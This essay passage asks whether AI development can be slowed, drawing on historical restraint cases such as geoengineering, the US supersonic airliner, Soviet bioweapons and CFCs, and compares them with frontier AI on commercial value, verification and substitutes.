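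AI Impacts, the research group that Katja Grace co-founded, uses a stricter test. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a case counts only if someone could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology and held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. The group has investigated three cases, listed in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*:

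- Geoengineering, meaning deliberate cooling of the planet, might be worth $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, but opposition from scientists and environmental groups has prevented most of the necessary experiments.
- Nuclear power might save $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year in countries that have restricted it.
- Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers might have saved trillions of dollars and at least 100,000 lives during the COVID-19 pandemic, but ethics boards rarely allow them.

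These estimates are rough. Rick Korzekwa's essay for AI Impacts, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws lessons from the cases, puts the annual cost of restricting nuclear power at tens of billions of dollars in some countries, more than the list's estimate for all countries combined. Korzekwa also raises a more serious doubt. Society might gain trillions from a technology while no company or official could capture much of the gain, in which case nobody in a position to act had a large temptation to resist. For example, a vaccine maker whose product arrives a month earlier may sell no more doses.

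Restraint seems to have hindered safety research in two of these cases. Opponents of geoengineering object that nobody has shown it to be safe, but they have stopped the small experiments that researchers need to show that. After the editor of a climate journal broke the taboo on the subject in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. AI Impacts also argues that restrictions on nuclear power left engineers with fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply and safely. A halt to AI development might also leave safety researchers with less to study, so anyone who wants to slow AI would have to decide which experiments should continue.

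### An airliner and a weapons programme

The American supersonic airliner is a popular example of successful restraint. President Kennedy announced a government-supported programme in 1963, and airlines reserved more than 100 of the planes. Its supporters warned that Europe or the Soviet Union would take the market if the United States hesitated. Opponents objected to the cost and the sonic booms, and scientists began to warn that exhaust from a large fleet could damage the ozone layer. Congress narrowly voted to end the funding in March 1971.

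The rivals did build theirs, as the supporters had warned, but only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and the British and French governments never recovered their development costs. The cancellation therefore shows that a government can leave a technological race, but not that it can do so when winning would be valuable. Safety research continued after the cancellation. The US Department of Transportation spent several years studying how high-flying aircraft affect the stratosphere, and that work helped prepare the science that others soon needed to study CFCs.

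The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and, within about two years, set up a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat to develop them on a larger scale. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom used the new genetic techniques to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. More than 60 people died in 1979 when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. The government blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the leak until 1992.

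The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, so the Soviet Union could cheat at little risk. Beliefs about the United States also helped keep the Soviet programme going. Ken Alibek, one of Biopreparat's leaders, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating as well, but President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. Defenders of the view that AI progress is inevitable can point out that a major power signed a treaty and ignored it. Critics can reply that the belief that the other side would never stop was false, and that inspections might have corrected it.

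The historian Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, wants people to hold off building human-level AI until they can show that it is stable and obedient, but thinks history gives little reason to expect them to wait.

### Why the lists don't give a success rate

The 160 candidates are weak evidence that restraint is common, because researchers find these cases through people who already know about them. AI Impacts describes its search as brainstorming, asking other people and reading related work. This is a sensible way to find instructive examples, but it can't reliably show how often restraint occurs.

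Many of the candidates are probably examples of a company or an army dropping a bad idea rather than showing restraint. Maas suggested on Verfassungsblog that electric cars lost their early market share partly because drivers thought petrol engines more masculine and wanted to go touring. But the batteries of 1910 were heavy and gave a short range, which would have discouraged touring whatever drivers thought about masculinity. Nuclear-powered aircraft were risky, but they were also expensive, and long-range missiles made them much less useful.

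Suppose a historian finds that 40 of the 160 candidates were in fact dangerous, valuable and deliberately abandoned. If there were 80 dangerous and valuable technologies in history, people held back half the time, but if there were 800, they did so only 5% of the time. Nobody has a full list of these technologies. Maas describes a bias in which historians overlook what nobody built, which would make the true number of abandoned technologies higher than 40. The original list, however, is too long because it includes unprofitable ideas. We don't know which error is larger.

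A better study would choose its cases before knowing how they ended. Researchers could take every technology that American or Soviet defense planners recommended for development in, say, 1955, record how much the planners valued each one, and then trace what happened to it. Expert forecasts from the time would also help to separate ideas that seemed inevitable from ideas that only look abandoned in hindsight. Magazine articles are less reliable but can still be revealing. In *The myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf looks back at *WIRED*'s coverage of human cloning from 1997 to 2002, which presented cloned people as the future and urged readers to get used to the idea. In one article, Microsoft's chief technology officer called the fear of clones another form of racism. Barnett and colleagues say there are no human clones because cloning offers no quick advantage. That may be right,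 but some prominent technologists expected human cloning to arrive anyway.

### What is different about AI

The cases most often cited in support of slowing AI involved technologies that were easier to control in several ways.

| | CFCs | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial value | About 2% of DuPont's sales | Almost none in 1974 | Large, but dependent on governments | Central to some of the world's most valuable companies |
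| Developers | A handful of large producers | A small scientific community | A few manufacturers, each needing a license | A few companies at the frontier, with many others close behind |
| Verification | Producers reported output, and scientists could measure the atmosphere | Difficult, but funders could withhold money | Power stations are hard to hide | Data centers are visible, but their computations are not |
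| Substitute | Chemists had found several by 1980 | Weakened bacteria allowed most work to continue | Coal and gas | Disputed |

Commercial value is the hardest difference for critics to dismiss. DuPont said that ending CFC production would have no meaningful effect on its financial results, and it expected to earn more from the substitutes. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business that could replace their AI revenue. In 2023 AI Impacts described its three cases as large next to annual spending on AI, which it put at about $100 billion. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic alone had combined annualized revenue of about that amount. AI Impacts also expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. A critic could answer that a law can change which product is profitable, as it did for refrigerants, and that customers who fear liability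 might pay more for a system with guarantees. That is possible, but governments would have to impose the law on companies far richer and more influential than the refrigerant makers.

The number of developers is less discouraging, since fewer than half a dozen major producers made most of the world's CFCs and a similar number of companies now train the most capable models. Defenders of the inevitability claim emphasize the companies just behind, which could take the lead if the others stopped. DuPont had a similar worry about European producers during the CFC negotiations, and it supported the treaty on the condition that they would gain no advantage from it. Each large producer can accept a rule much more easily if it binds all of them. But the main CFC producers were all in countries on fairly good terms with one another, while the most important AI developers are in the United States and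 China.

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* offers critics a useful distinction between preventing an invention and stopping the spread of one that already exists. Stopping the spread is much harder, because people who copy a technology already have the design and know that it works. Governments would therefore find it much easier to limit training of the next generation of models than to take today's models away from everyone who has a copy. The distinction is less reassuring if researchers can reach the next generation by improving methods on computers they already own.

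Anyone can tell that a company is building a nuclear power station, but AI Impacts notes that a data center training a dangerous AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Defenders think AI more closely resembles the Soviet laboratories, which used ordinary medical research as cover. Critics can reply that specialized chips are much easier to trace than germs, which need little more than a laboratory. On the evidence so far, AI falls between nuclear power and biological weapons in how easily it can be verified, because large computers are easier to find than to inspect.

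How much a rule can tolerate failure may matter even more. Two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a rule that most builders follow prevents most of the harm. A single AI system might endanger everyone, so a rule that 95% of developers followed could still fail completely. Critics rarely discuss this when they cite successful restraint. Defenders also face this problem, since safety research that only careful companies use could fail in the same way.

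Maas sees several other features of past restraint that AI mostly lacks, including a long development period with no profitable products. But he also lists neural networks among the delayed technologies. The substitute in that case was symbolic AI, which relies on explicit rules. By his account, early hardware and funding favored it, and this may have held neural networks back by decades. The better method did eventually win without a treaty or a moratorium, which supports defenders of the inevitability narrative, but critics can point to the delay. For years, a funder looking at neural networks' results would have reasonably concluded that they couldn't compete.

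DuPont would have given much the same answer about CFC substitutes in 1982. But its chemists had already spent several years and millions of dollars looking for them, so they knew which compounds to try when the law changed. Scientist AI and systems with proved limits have not yet had that kind of research. If governments restricted frontier AI, companies might need much longer to offer an alternative than the five years DuPont estimated.
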